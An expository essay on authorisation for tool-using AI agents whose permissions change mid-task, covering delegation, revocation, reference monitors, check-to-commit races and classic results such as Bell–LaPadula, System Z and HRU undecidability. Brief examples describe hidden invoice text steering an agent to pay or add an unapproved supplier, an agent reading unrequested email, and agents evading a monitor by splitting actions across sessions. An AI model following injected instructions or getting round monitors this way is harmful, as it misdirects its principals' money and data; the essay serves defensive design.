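# Agent authorisation when permissions change during a task: delegation, consent and revocation

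## What an agent's permissions are, and what a safety proof about them says

Authorisation is the part of computer security that determines which actions a person or program may take, and on which resources. It differs from authentication, which establishes who is making a request. A clerk can prove who she is and still have no right to open a particular file. Researchers have worked on authorisation since people first shared computers, and for some systems they can prove mathematically that every action stays within the permissions the owners have given.

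An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out on somebody's behalf through tools such as a payment service or an email account. Its permissions can change during a task, for example when someone approves an extra step, the agent hands part of the work to another agent, or an employer withdraws the authority of the employee who set the task. A safety proof that assumes fixed permissions may no longer hold after such a change.

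### An agent that pays invoices

A company lets Mara, its finance lead, pay approved suppliers up to €10,000 in total. She asks an agent to pay twelve invoices. The agent keeps six and starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to pay the other six. Halfway through, the company withdraws Mara's authority while one of the sub-agent's payments is still queued at the payment service.

The company, Mara, the agent and the sub-agent are all principals, meaning persons, organisations or programs that can hold, give or use authority. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called the principal "the unit of accountability" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial whose design principles the literature on agents still uses. If the agent logs in as Mara, the records show only Mara, so nobody can later tell her payments from the agent's. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*,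 therefore require that agents have their own identities and act only under a user's delegation.

A grant is a recorded act by which one principal gives another permission to do something. The company's decision about Mara is a grant, and so are Mara's instruction to the agent and the agent's handover to the sub-agent. The last two are also delegations, because the giver passes on some of its own authority. The essay *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* contrasts delegated authority with standing authority, which comes with a role and lasts until someone changes it. Mara has standing authority, while the agent has delegated authority that covers twelve invoices and should end when they are done. Revocation is the withdrawal of a grant, as when the company withdraws its grant to Mara.

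Suppose one of the invoices comes from a supplier who is not on the approved list. Neither the agent nor Mara may pay it. If a person entitled to make the exception approves the payment, that act is consent, because it permits an action that was not permitted before. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this an approval, a term that covers both confirming a sensitive step and widening an existing grant.

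The agent cannot be relied on to enforce its own permissions, because an invoice might contain hidden text telling the language model to send the money elsewhere, and the model might comply. Enforcement therefore needs a monitor, a component outside the agent that allows or refuses each action. The first goal of *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that delegate to one another, is that the monitor should not rely on the language model, since the model may have read the malicious instruction. In the example, the monitor checks each payment request before it reaches the payment service and compares the payee with the supplier list, regardless of what the agent has read.

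A monitor helps only if the agent cannot get around it. Complete mediation means that every protected action passes through the monitor. It fails if, for example, the agent also has the password to the company's online bank. Saltzer and Schroeder added that if a system remembers the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result when authority changes.

The company can stop the queued payment until the payment service releases it to the bank. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still stop an action from taking effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires the authority check and the effect to happen at the commit point as one indivisible step, because the agent may lose its permission after preparing a request but before the request takes effect.

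### The access matrix and what it leaves out

The usual way to write down who may do what is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described an access matrix with a row for each party that can act, a column for each thing that needs protecting, and a set of rights in each cell. Just before the company withdraws Mara's authority, the matrix for the example looks like this, if the sub-agent has invoices 7 to 12:

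| Principal | Payment account | Invoices 1–6 | Invoices 7–12 | Supplier list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | own | own | own | own |
| Mara | pay approved suppliers, up to €10,000 in total; delegate | read | read | read |
| Agent | pay invoices 1–12; delegate | read | read | read |
| Sub-agent | pay invoices 7–12 | none | read | read |

The entry "delegate" serves the same purpose as Lampson's copy flag, a mark on a right that lets the holder pass that right on. He wanted the flag so that a program still full of bugs could not give away access it had received. The sub-agent has no "delegate" entry, so it cannot authorise a third agent to pay its invoices.

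Grants and revocations edit the matrix. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, treated the matrix as the state of a system and wrote the edits as short commands. One command checks that the person giving a right owns the file, then enters the right in the recipient's cell. Another deletes the entry. They left the order of commands open because accesses and changes of privilege happen unpredictably in real systems. So the company's revocation may arrive before the sub-agent's next payment, after it, or after the payment is prepared but before it is released.

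A filled-in matrix is a permission snapshot, which records who may do what at one moment. It is enough to decide some requests but not all. For example, Mara's limit allows a further €700 invoice if the agents have paid out €2,000, but not if they have paid out €9,500. The matrix cell is the same in both cases, so the monitor must also track the running total.

The monitor also has to record where each permission came from, because two different histories could lead to the table above. In the first, the sub-agent's right to pay comes only from the chain of grants from the company to Mara to the agent to the sub-agent. In the second, the company has also granted the sub-agent the right to pay invoices 7 to 12 directly. If the company then revokes Mara's grant, under a rule that permissions end when no other grant supports them, the queued payment is still authorised only in the second history.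 The table is the same in both, so the monitor can't use it alone to determine whether the payment is still authorised.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, made this precise. For a history *h*, meaning the sequence of grants, revocations and uses so far, they consider every sequence *z* that could validly follow:

ρ(*h*) = { *z* : *h* followed by *z* is valid throughout }

A monitor may treat two histories as the same only if ρ is the same for both. Otherwise the right answers differ on some future sequence, and a monitor that treats the histories as the same will give a wrong answer for one of them. The authority state is everything a monitor must store to decide present and future requests, including who granted what to whom.

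Their counting argument applies to the running example. In their model, a principal has a right exactly when an unbroken chain of live grants connects it to the root, which here is the company. The example starts with grants from the company to Mara, from Mara to the agent, and from the agent to the sub-agent. Three more grants could be added without changing who can pay: company to agent, company to sub-agent, and Mara to sub-agent. Each may be present or absent, so there are 2³ = 8 situations with the same current permissions. For any two of these situations, there is some series of revocations after which the correct decisions differ. With *N* principals below the root, there are at least 2 to the power *N*(*N*−1)/2 such situations.

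The memory required by the formula is small. For ten principals and one right, the exponent is 45, so it takes 45 bits to distinguish histories that lead to the same current access, and roughly a hundred bits to store the model's whole authority state. Real systems need more because the model leaves out amounts and expiry dates, but storage is hardly the obstacle. If a system overwrites its table and keeps no record of the grants behind it, that information is lost and cannot be recomputed later. Choi and colleagues also show that without revocation, the list of currently authorised principals is sufficient under their rules, so a snapshot can be enough in a system where permissions only accumulate.

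### What an authorisation proof establishes

An authorisation proof begins with a model of the system: the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to the next. For the invoices, a state might contain the authority state, the payments waiting and the payments made. The steps include a proposal by an agent, a decision by the monitor and the release of a payment. The model lets agents propose paying anyone any sum at any time. Because it allows every proposal, a proof about the monitor is possible even when nobody can predict what the agents will do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a language model's output as an input to the authorisation decision, never as the decision itself.

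The next part is a property that should hold in every state the system can reach. Here, the property could be that every released payment went to an approved supplier and that released payments total no more than €10,000.

The proof then uses induction. Before any payment the total is zero, so the property holds at the start. Suppose it holds after *k* payments, with a total of *s*, and the monitor releases another payment of *a* euros. The monitor does so only if the payee is on the list and *s* + *a* ≤ 10,000, so the property still holds. Since the start is safe and no step makes a safe state unsafe, every reachable state is safe, however many payments are made. Testing cannot establish this, because tests cover only the runs that someone tried.

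*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a proof of this form for agents that delegate. It first shows that each delegated permission is no wider than the one it came from. Because delegation chains are finite, every permission can be traced back to an original grant that covers it. Induction on the number of actions the monitor has admitted then shows that all their effects fall within what somebody granted. The proof depends on stated assumptions about the monitor, including that its decision procedure and its store of permissions are the ones the designers intended.

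The small proof about invoices depends on how the model divides events into steps. The model treats checking a payment and releasing it as a single step. If the agent and the sub-agent can each have a €700 payment checked against a total of €9,000 before either is released, both payments pass and the company pays €10,400 in total. The induction is sound, but it doesn't cover this case because the model has no step in which a payment has been checked but not yet released.

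The conclusion also doesn't rule out mistakes that the permissions allow. If an approved supplier bills twice for one delivery and the agent pays both bills within the limit, both payments are permitted but one is a mistake. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* separates its result about effects from the claim that the agent's actions serve the user's goal. The result about effects holds even if the component that judges whether an action serves that goal is unreliable, but the claim about the goal needs a further assumption.

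An action can also be permitted but unwanted when the written permissions are broader than the request. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives the example of an office assistant with access to a calendar, email and internal messaging. A user asks it only to find free meeting slots in the calendar. If it also reads related emails and contacts people, those calls are all within its tool permissions, though the user never authorised them. A proof that the assistant stays within its tool permissions would still hold. The proof can rule out those calls only if someone writes the narrower request into the policy.

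Safety does not guarantee that the work gets done, since a monitor that refuses everything satisfies the invoice property. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) prove safety and the preservation of legitimate workflows separately in *Agenra*, a language for writing agents' permissions. They use a report-delivery application to show that preserving workflows does not guarantee safety. Raising the application's quota of sent reports left every existing client working but also allowed a second approved report to go out. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority.

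### Why permissions change while an agent works

A conventional program makes requests that its programmers wrote in advance. An agent receives a goal and works out its requests as it goes, revising its plan when a step fails or produces an unexpected result. The person who delegates the task therefore cannot list beforehand the permissions it will need. In the invoice example, Mara may learn of the unapproved supplier only when the agent opens the ninth invoice. Someone then has to approve the payment or leave it unpaid.

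The permissions an agent needs also change as a task progresses. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has it reviewed and sends it to a named recipient. It first needs permission to read the records and, if it uses an outside service to process them, to disclose them to that service. It then needs permission to share the draft with another principal for review and to release information outside the organisation on delivery, because permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. The process may outlast its approvals, so a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message already queued.

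The owner could issue all these permissions at the start and never change them, which would keep the proof simple. But the agent could then send reports during the hours when it should only be reading. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority when a specific action requires it, on the old principle that a program should have the least privilege its job allows. Following that principle means repeatedly granting and withdrawing permissions, so careful security practice itself causes permissions to change during a task.

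Like the plan, the set of participants is not fixed in advance. Ibrahim and Li observe that agents discover and interact with other agents at run time, so nobody can define the system's boundary at design time. The available tools also change. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code.

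For a short, predictable job, it may still be sensible to freeze the permissions and start a new task whenever something new comes up. This deals with midway approvals and unexpected sub-agents, but not with the company's decision about Mara, which comes from outside the task and can't be put off until the task ends. Saltzer and Schroeder described this difficulty in 1975 for a person reading a file. Letting the reader finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the reader's work.

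These arguments are mostly based on how agents are built, and we can't tell from them how often permissions change while agents are in use. There is some evidence that the resulting failures occur in products. Santos-Grueiro examined seventeen fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed, for example because a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the agent did.

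## Where a proof assumes that permissions stay fixed

The invoice proof in the previous section allows the total to rise with every payment but assumes that the company never changes the €10,000 limit or the supplier list. It is a fixed-authority proof, which shows that a system stays within its permissions if those permissions or the rules behind them do not change while the system runs. This assumption is easy to miss because an author may express it only by using the same letter for the permissions throughout. The lines that depend on the assumption are easier to find in a shorter proof.

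### A short proof

Let *P* be the set of permitted actions. The monitor admits a request only if the request is in *P*. Complete mediation holds, so no action takes effect unless the monitor has admitted it. The claim is that every action that takes effect is in *P*.

1. At the start no action has taken effect, so the claim holds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for the first *n* actions, and action *a* takes effect next.
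3. By complete mediation the monitor admitted *a*, so it found *a* in *P*.
4. Therefore *a* is in *P*, as are the *n* earlier actions, and the claim holds for *n* + 1 actions.

Now suppose that *P* can change, and write *P*(check) for the permissions at the moment when the monitor checked *a*. Step 3 shows only that *a* is in *P*(check). Someone relying on the proof may want to know something else:

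- whether *a* is in *P*(effect), so that it was still permitted when it took effect;
- whether *a* is in *P*(start), so that it was within what the owners first allowed;
- whether *a* is in *P*(now), so that it complies with the current rules.

A proof of any one of these statements proves the others as long as *P* never changes, but if *P* does change, any of them can be true while another is false.

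The proof relies on the permissions *P* staying constant in four places. It assumes that *P* is the same when an action is checked and when it takes effect, that no action changes *P*, that a snapshot of the permissions is enough to make all later decisions, and that the current rules are the ones that allowed the earlier actions. Each assumption can fail within two or three steps.

### A revocation between the check and the effect

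Three events affect the sub-agent's queued payment of, say, €700. The monitor checks it, the payment service commits it by releasing it to the bank, and the company revokes Mara's authority. The check comes before the commit, but the revocation can come before both, between them or after both.

| Order of events | What the monitor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation, check, commit | Refuses the payment, so the commit never happens | The company pays nothing |
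| Check, revocation, commit | Admits the payment under the old permissions | The company pays after withdrawing the authority |
| Check, commit, revocation | Admits the payment under the old permissions | The company pays while the authority is in force |

Only the middle order fails, because the payment is in *P*(check) but not in *P*(effect). Better rules for the monitor would not help, since its decision was correct at the time of the check. The system has to either prevent revocation between the check and the commit or check again at the commit point.

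The longer the gap, the more likely the middle order becomes, and a system that saves the results of its checks for reuse can make the gap very long. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted saved results updated and advised designers to be sceptical of saving them at all. Suppose the monitor checks Mara's authority at nine o'clock and reuses the answer for all twelve invoices. If the company revokes her authority at ten, every invoice still unpaid falls into the middle row of the table.

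### An action that changes the permissions

Suppose the company also lets the agent edit the supplier list to correct bank details. An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction for the language model to add a new supplier. The agent adds the supplier and then pays it. The monitor admits both actions, and each is in *P* both when it is checked and when it takes effect. But the payment was not in *P*(start), and nobody at the company decided to approve this supplier.

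Delegation breaks the assumption in the same way, even without an attack. The agent gives the sub-agent the right to pay invoice 7, and the sub-agent pays it. The sub-agent could not pay anything before the handover, so this payment was not in *P*(start) either, although the company wanted it. Guaranteeing that no principal ever goes beyond its initial permissions would therefore forbid ordinary delegation. A weaker guarantee, that every action is permitted when it happens, would also accept the fraudulent supplier. The proof needs a further rule about which changes to *P* are acceptable and who may make them. Even with such a rule, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no general procedure can decide for every set of rules of this kind whether someone could eventually acquire a given right.

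### A decision that depends on what has already happened

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. It sends the order, the connection times out, and it orders again. If the shop received the first order, the agent has bought two items. The permission "buy this item" was in the snapshot both times and had not changed. The same thing can happen without a timeout if the agent delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one item. Together they exceed the limit on the task, even though each stays within its own limit.

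A common remedy for the repeated order is to give the operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the shop can recognise the second request as a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is less reliable with agents than with conventional programs. After a timeout, an agent may revise its plan, split the request or switch to another tool, and the new attempt may not carry the old identifier. For the two purchasing agents, the monitor has to check the remaining quantity and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

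Letting membership in *P* depend on the authority state as well as the request repairs the short proof. The induction still works, but the set of permitted actions can then change every time an action takes effect. In the example, the set contains the purchase before the first order but not afterwards. The rule that computes the set from the authority state can still stay constant.

### Earlier actions under later rules

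An agent pays a supplier on the company's approved list at nine o'clock, and the company removes that supplier from the list at ten. Nobody has done anything wrong, but the statement "every payment went to a supplier on the list" has become false.

A later change in permissions can also hide a violation. Suppose a fault in the monitor lets the agent pay an unapproved supplier at nine, and the company approves that supplier at ten for future work. The supplier is now on the approved list, so an auditor who compares the payments with the current list will miss the violation. For past payments, the property should be that each payee was on the list when the payment took effect. To check this, the auditor needs the old versions of the list and a record of when each one applied.

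Some actions continue after the rules change. If an employee has a file open when the company withdraws her right to read it, she can keep reading unless the system also closes the file. Correctly specifying the time at which the property holds doesn't solve this, because her access continues under rules that forbid it.

### Forbidden combinations of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a theorem about agents under the explicit assumption that permissions stay fixed. The paper's main example is an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email. Neither permission alone can leak a document, but the two together can. The proposed monitor therefore keeps a list *X* of pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session, and a record of the types that have occurred so far. It refuses any action that would complete a pair on the list. The agent may send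 external email only until it has read a confidential document, so the monitor's decisions depend on earlier actions.

The Composition Soundness theorem concerns prohibited outcomes such as a data leak. It assumes that each outcome requires at least one specific pair of action types. If *X* contains at least one required pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of admitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome.

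The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a sequence of admitted actions produced a prohibited outcome. Then both types in some pair on the list, *t* and *u*, must have occurred. Say *t* came first. When the monitor evaluated the action of type *u*, its record already contained *t*, so it would have refused the action. This contradicts the assumption that it admitted every action.

Muruaga attaches three conditions to the theorem:

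- **The list is complete.** If *X* lacks the pair that an outcome requires, the proof has nothing to say about that outcome. In one benchmark, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks from 0% to 39.9%.
- **Admission is serialised.** The monitor must finish one decision before it starts the next. Otherwise one sub-agent's request to read and another's request to send could both pass against a record that contains neither.
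- **The list is static within a session.** The proof takes a pair from the list that defines the guarantee and then assumes that the monitor finds the same pair on the list it consults at the second action.

A user can remove pairs from the list *X* by declaring a purpose, such as reading a confidential report and sending it to an outside auditor. The user must declare the purpose before the session starts, and the language model can't alter it. The theorem then applies to the reduced list, which stays fixed until the session ends.

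Suppose a user asks only for a summary of the report. After the agent has read the report, she decides that the auditor should receive the summary and consents to the agent emailing it. A monitor that follows the design would still refuse the email. The design does include approvals, which are single-use tokens tied to one exact action, but an approval satisfies only one of the six conditions an action must pass, and the forbidden pair would block the email.

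She could start a new session with the new purpose declared. That keeps the theorem's conditions intact, but the new session starts without the old one's record of action types. Muruaga's tests show that an agent that reads in one session and sends in another gets past the restriction, even if nobody has lifted it. Freezing permissions and starting a new session after each change is therefore safe only if the relevant history carries over.

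Alternatively, the developers could let her consent delete the pair from *X* during the session. The monitor would then allow the email, and the proof would fail at the step "it would have refused the action". The deletion would also permit far more than she agreed to, because *X* lists types of action. Removing the pair lifts the restriction on every confidential document the agent may read and every outside address it may write to, not only on this summary and this auditor.

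If the pair is put back on the list after the email, the record already contains both types. The statement "no pair on the list has occurred" is then false, even though the user consented to everything that happened, and the monitor would refuse to let the agent read any more confidential documents or send any more external email.

Widening a permission deletes a pair from the list. The proved property, "no pair on the list has occurred", stays true but protects against less because the list is shorter. Narrowing a permission adds a pair, which makes the property false at once if both types in that pair have already occurred, even though the change is meant to increase protection.

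### The Bell–LaPadula theorem

The same asymmetry appears in one of the earliest security theorems. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) models a computer that holds classified military information. A state of the model consists of *b*, the set of accesses currently open; *M*, an access matrix; and *f*, the security levels. These levels include a clearance for each running program, a classification for each file, and need-to-know categories, such as project names, for both.

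A state is secure if every open access satisfies two requirements: the program's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification, and the program has every category that the file carries. Writing a star for the values after a step, the theorem's conditions on each step are:

1. *f*\* = *f*, so the levels do not change;
2. every access in *b*\* that was not in *b* satisfies the security requirements under *f*\*.

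If every possible step meets both conditions, a system that starts in a secure state stays secure. An access that was already open satisfied the requirements under *f*, and it still does because *f*\* = *f*. A new access satisfies them by the second condition. By induction, every later state is also secure.

The theorem is false without the first condition. Suppose a program with secret clearance has a secret file open, and the system lowers the program's clearance to confidential. If the program opens nothing new, the second condition holds because there is no new access to test, but the program is now reading a file above its clearance.

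Bell and LaPadula then proved a revised theorem that permits some changes. A program's clearance may rise and a file's classification may fall. Likewise, a program may gain categories and a file may lose them. An open access stays legitimate under these changes because

new clearance ≥ old clearance ≥ old classification ≥ new classification.

All of these changes widen access. Bell and LaPadula's 1973 proof did not cover changes that narrow it, such as revoking a permission or lowering a clearance. They described their work on those cases as undocumented and thought such changes raised severe questions about whether the resulting system would be viable.

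The theorem lets the access matrix change freely, but only because the definition of security does not include the matrix, as Bell and LaPadula noted. A system could satisfy the theorem while ignoring every entry in the matrix, so the theorem does not guarantee that the permissions recorded there are enforced.

A later version of the model, from 1976, includes the matrix in the definition and no longer requires constant levels. McLean restated its theorem in plain words in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985). A system that starts secure stays secure if each step withdraws any existing access that violates the new rules and adds none that violates them. This covers revocation, since a step that lowers a clearance must also close the files that the program may no longer read.

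McLean thought this theorem too obvious to be useful. To show how little it established, he reversed one of the model's rules, so that programs could copy secret information into unclassified files, and proved the corresponding theorem for the reversed model. The induction works for any definition of a secure state, so it cannot show that the definition is a good one.

### System Z and the tranquility condition

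Two years later McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, described System Z, which meets the Bell–LaPadula definition of security but lets any program access any file. The system has only one type of action. When a program requests any kind of access to a file, the system downgrades every program and file to the lowest level, enters the permission in the matrix and opens the access. Every state is secure by the definition because everything is at the same level, so no program reads above its clearance.

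For each payment request, an equivalent monitor for the invoices would add the payee to the supplier list, raise the limit if necessary and release the payment. In every state, all payments would have gone to approved suppliers and the total paid would be within the limit.

McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. He proposed a definition of a secure action under which a step that changes a security level may change nothing else and must leave no open access in violation. A step that changes an entry in the matrix needs a request from the file's owner. System Z fails this test because its one action changes levels, permissions and accesses together. McLean was not satisfied with his own definition either, because it would let someone raise a program's clearance while the program had nothing open, and the program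 could then open files it should never read.

Some defenders of the model replied that it implicitly includes tranquility, the principle that the security level of an object does not change while the object is in use. McLean rejected this because the 1976 version never mentions tranquility and includes a rule that violates it. He added that a system that allowed no exceptions to the principle would be too restrictive to be practical.

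Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, answered that tranquility was in the 1973 report and was exactly the prohibition needed to exclude System Z. Both men have a point, because the 1973 theorem includes the condition *f*\* = *f*, but McLean was criticising the 1976 version, whose theorem does not.

Bell distinguished two forms of the principle. Under strong tranquility, the security levels of objects never change after the initial state. Under weak tranquility, they change only when a subject authorised to make the change explicitly requests it. He also described a legitimate use for System Z's rule. Military observers may carry a computer that must destroy its sensitive data if they are about to be captured. The computer overwrites every file and then marks the empty files as unclassified. The model does not represent the overwriting, so in the model the computer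 just downgrades everything, as System Z does. Bell thought designers should be able to use a model to find such a rule and then decide for themselves whether they want it.

Bell also objected that one example cannot show that every definition based on secure states must fail. That is logically fair, but the example does extend to a large class of definitions. If a definition only compares accesses with the permissions in the same state, and actions can change those permissions without restriction, a system can satisfy it by changing the permissions to fit the accesses. The disputed definition was also influential. *The Foundations of Computer Security*, an essay that discusses System Z, said it was widely accepted that a system is secure if it produces only secure states, and that the TCSEC, the United States Department of Defense's criteria for evaluating computer systems, embodied this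 idea.

Both authors agreed that a system with this rule meets the model's definition, but they disagreed about whether the model or its users should exclude the rule. For an agent's permissions, McLean's position seems safer, because a proof that omits the restriction on changes will succeed just as easily as one that includes it, so designers can't tell from the proof's success that the restriction is missing. Weak tranquility would supply the restriction, but the monitor needs information about who requested each change and whether that person was entitled to make it. An authority state that records grants can contain this information, but a permission snapshot does not.

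At least one current agent system, Progent, has a rule of this kind. Muruaga describes how it checks agents' tool calls against written policies. Its latest version uses an automated solver to classify each policy update as a narrowing or an expansion. It applies narrowings automatically but requires explicit approval for expansions, so the monitor cannot widen its own policy whenever an agent asks. A policy can still narrow after an action is checked but before it takes effect, so the rule alone does not determine what happens to a queued payment.

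### When it is reasonable to fix the permissions

The induction is much easier when permissions stay fixed. With a constant *P*, the proof only has to show that admitting an action preserves the property. Once permissions can change, every form of grant, approval and revocation is another kind of step that needs its own argument. Bell and LaPadula described their first theorem as covering only the most trivial secure systems that might be viable in practice, and presented it as groundwork for later results.

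Assuming that permissions stay fixed also keeps the claim clear. The proof shows that the monitor enforces a given policy, but not whether that policy is right. If the policy can change during the run, the author also has to say which changes are right, and that may depend on an organisation's rules about who can approve what.

Bell's 1988 reply gives a good test of whether the simplification is acceptable. A model must include every relevant transition and describe each one correctly, because analysing an incomplete model has little value. A model with fixed permissions can pass this test for an agent that looks up one calendar entry, if nobody can change the agent's permission until it finishes. It fails for the invoices because the company can withdraw Mara's authority at any time, and the model omits that event.

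Developers can sometimes enforce the assumption, as Muruaga does with the list of forbidden pairs. But they can't stop a revocation that comes from outside the task, such as the company's decision about Mara.

A fixed-authority proof can still be part of a longer argument when permissions change. If the run is divided into intervals at each change, *P* is constant within every interval. The proof then covers any action whose check and effect fall in the same interval, provided that membership in *P* depends only on the request. For the invoices, it covers payments that the monitor checked and the service released before the revocation, as well as any requests that the monitor checks afterwards. It does not cover the queued payment, which was checked before the revocation but would take effect after it. Such actions need a separate argument, and another is needed to show that the running total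 carries over correctly from one interval to the next.

Readers are more likely to notice that this extra work is necessary if a paper states its assumptions clearly. A table in Zhou and Zhang's survey lists the key dependencies of seventeen groups of agent access-control mechanisms. These include "update authority" for checks on tool calls and "revocation rules" for systems that track sessions and delegation. The table does not list fixed permissions as a dependency for any group, but each entry is only a few words long, so the underlying papers may still state that assumption.

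*Bounded Agents* provides firmer evidence because readers can compare its theorem with later summaries. The text directly after the proof includes the static list among the conditions, and another passage describes the result as holding for a fixed policy. But Muruaga's summary table gives only a complete list and serialised admission as assumptions, and Zhou and Zhang report only adequate restrictions and decisions made one at a time. A developer who relied on either summary could reasonably but wrongly believe that the theorem still applied after adding a button that lets users lift a restriction during a session.

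## Who may change permissions, and whether safety can then be decided

A proof that covers changing permissions needs rules for who may change them. The company might let anyone who can pay invoices appoint a helper, and let a helper step in when the payer is away. Even if each rule looks harmless, a series of permitted changes could give a principal a right it should not have, so someone has to check for this. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman formalised this check in 1976 in what is usually called the HRU model. Whether the check can be decided depends on what the rules are allowed to do.

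### Rules written as commands

A state of the HRU model consists of the current principals, the current objects and the access matrix. Principals count as objects too, so one principal can hold rights over another. A rule is a command with a list of conditions and a list of operations. Each condition tests that a right is present in a cell of the matrix, and conditions cannot test that a right is absent. The six operations enter a right in a cell, delete a right from a cell, create or destroy a principal, and create or destroy any other object. Commands have no loops or branches, and if any condition fails, the command does nothing.

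The company's two rules look like this:

```
share_work(payer, helper, account)
    if pay in (payer, account)
    then enter prepare into (helper, account)

cover_absence(worker, account)
    if prepare in (worker, account)
    then enter pay into (worker, account)
```

The model can't represent whether the payer is away, so cover_absence can run at any time. Suppose the company wants the sub-agent to check invoices but never pay them.

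| Step | Agent's rights over the account | Sub-agent's rights over the account |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pay | none |
| share_work(agent, sub-agent, account) | pay | prepare |
| cover_absence(sub-agent, account) | pay | prepare, pay |

The starting matrix contains nothing wrong, and no single command can give the sub-agent the right to pay, but two permitted steps together can. The company could fix this by making cover_absence also require the worker to hold a right called deputy. If only Mara holds that right and no command can enter it for anyone else, the sub-agent can't use cover_absence.

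In HRU, a command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting state is safe for that right if no sequence of commands leaks it. By this definition, the starting matrix above is unsafe for pay under the original two commands, even though it looks fine before any command runs.

Harrison and colleagues pointed out that leaks are not always bad, since any useful system lets people share. To get a meaningful answer, an analyst first removes from the matrix any principals the owner trusts not to pass the right on. Mara might qualify, but the agent does not, because hidden text in an invoice could lead it to run any command available to it.

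### Why no general procedure exists

With two principals, one account and two rights, pay and prepare, the account column has four possible entries. One is already there and the commands only add entries, so at most three steps can change anything, and an analyst can check every case by hand. Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide safety for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

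Their proof makes the access matrix imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite number of possible states, a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. Its rules determine, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, which state to enter and whether the head moves left or right. Such a machine can run any computer program, and no procedure can determine for every machine whether it will ever reach its final state.

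In the imitation, a principal represents each tape cell and owns the principal for the next cell, so ownership records the order of the cells. Each principal holds its cell's symbol as a right over itself. The principal for the cell under the head also holds the machine's current state in the same way, and the last principal holds a marker called end.

Suppose the machine is in state *q* over the second cell, which contains X. Its rule here is to write Y, enter state *p* and move left. The matching command checks that one principal owns the next and that this second principal holds *q* and X. It then replaces the second principal's *q* and X with Y and gives *p* to the first.

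| Tape cell | Rights before the command | Rights after the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | W, *p* |
| 2 | X, *q* | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y |
| 4 | Z, end | Z, end |

When the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new principal with a blank symbol and moves the end marker to it. The machine has at most one possible next move, so at most one command can run at each step, and the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that stands for the final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that decided safety for every system could therefore decide, for any Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state, which is impossible.

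Writing a separate procedure for each set of commands would not help either. Harrison and colleagues used a Turing machine that can run any program written on its tape to construct one set of commands for which no procedure can decide safety for every starting matrix.

A search can still find leaks. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (Amthor, 2017) describes a method that links each command that enters a right to the commands that require that right, then tries sequences along those links. For the payment rules, it would link share_work to cover_absence through the right to prepare, and so find the leak quickly. If a system is safe, however, the search may never stop, and having found no leak so far does not prove that the system is safe.

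### Single operations, fixed populations and a corrected proof

The imitation needs commands that do several things at once, such as creating a principal and giving it rights. Harrison and colleagues showed that safety is decidable when every command contains only one operation. A new principal then arrives without rights, and because commands recognise principals only by their rights, an existing principal can nearly always take its place in the sequence. This puts a limit on how long the shortest leaking sequence can be. With *g* kinds of right, *S* principals and *O* objects, their proof gives at most

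*g*(*S* + 1)(*O* + 1) + 1

steps before the leak. For the payment commands, with two rights, two principals and three objects, the limit is 25.

For any fixed set of commands, the time to decide safety grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. If the commands are part of the input, deciding whether a system is unsafe is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The restriction also rules out ordinary features, such as a command that creates a file and makes someone its owner, because that takes two operations. Harrison and colleagues therefore did not consider these systems realistic.

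"Protection in Operating Systems" also considers systems that can't create principals or objects. Such a system has a finite number of possible matrices, so a program could in principle examine them all. But deciding safety is PSPACE-complete, which means it needs only a moderate amount of memory but probably exponential time. For example, five principals and three resources make a matrix with five rows and eight columns, because principals are objects too. With four kinds of right, the matrix has 160 entries that can each be present or absent, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible matrices. Capping the number of sub-agents therefore makes safety decidable, but deciding it can still take a great deal of computation.

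In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in the proof for single-operation commands, which several textbooks had copied. The proof ignored deletions because no command can test for the absence of a right. But under HRU's definition, a leak occurs even when someone loses a right and regains it. In Tripunitara and Li's counterexample, a principal already holds a right, one command deletes it and another enters it, so a leak can occur only if the deletion runs first. Their corrected proof allows for such deletions and reaches the same conclusion about complexity, with a somewhat longer limit in some cases.

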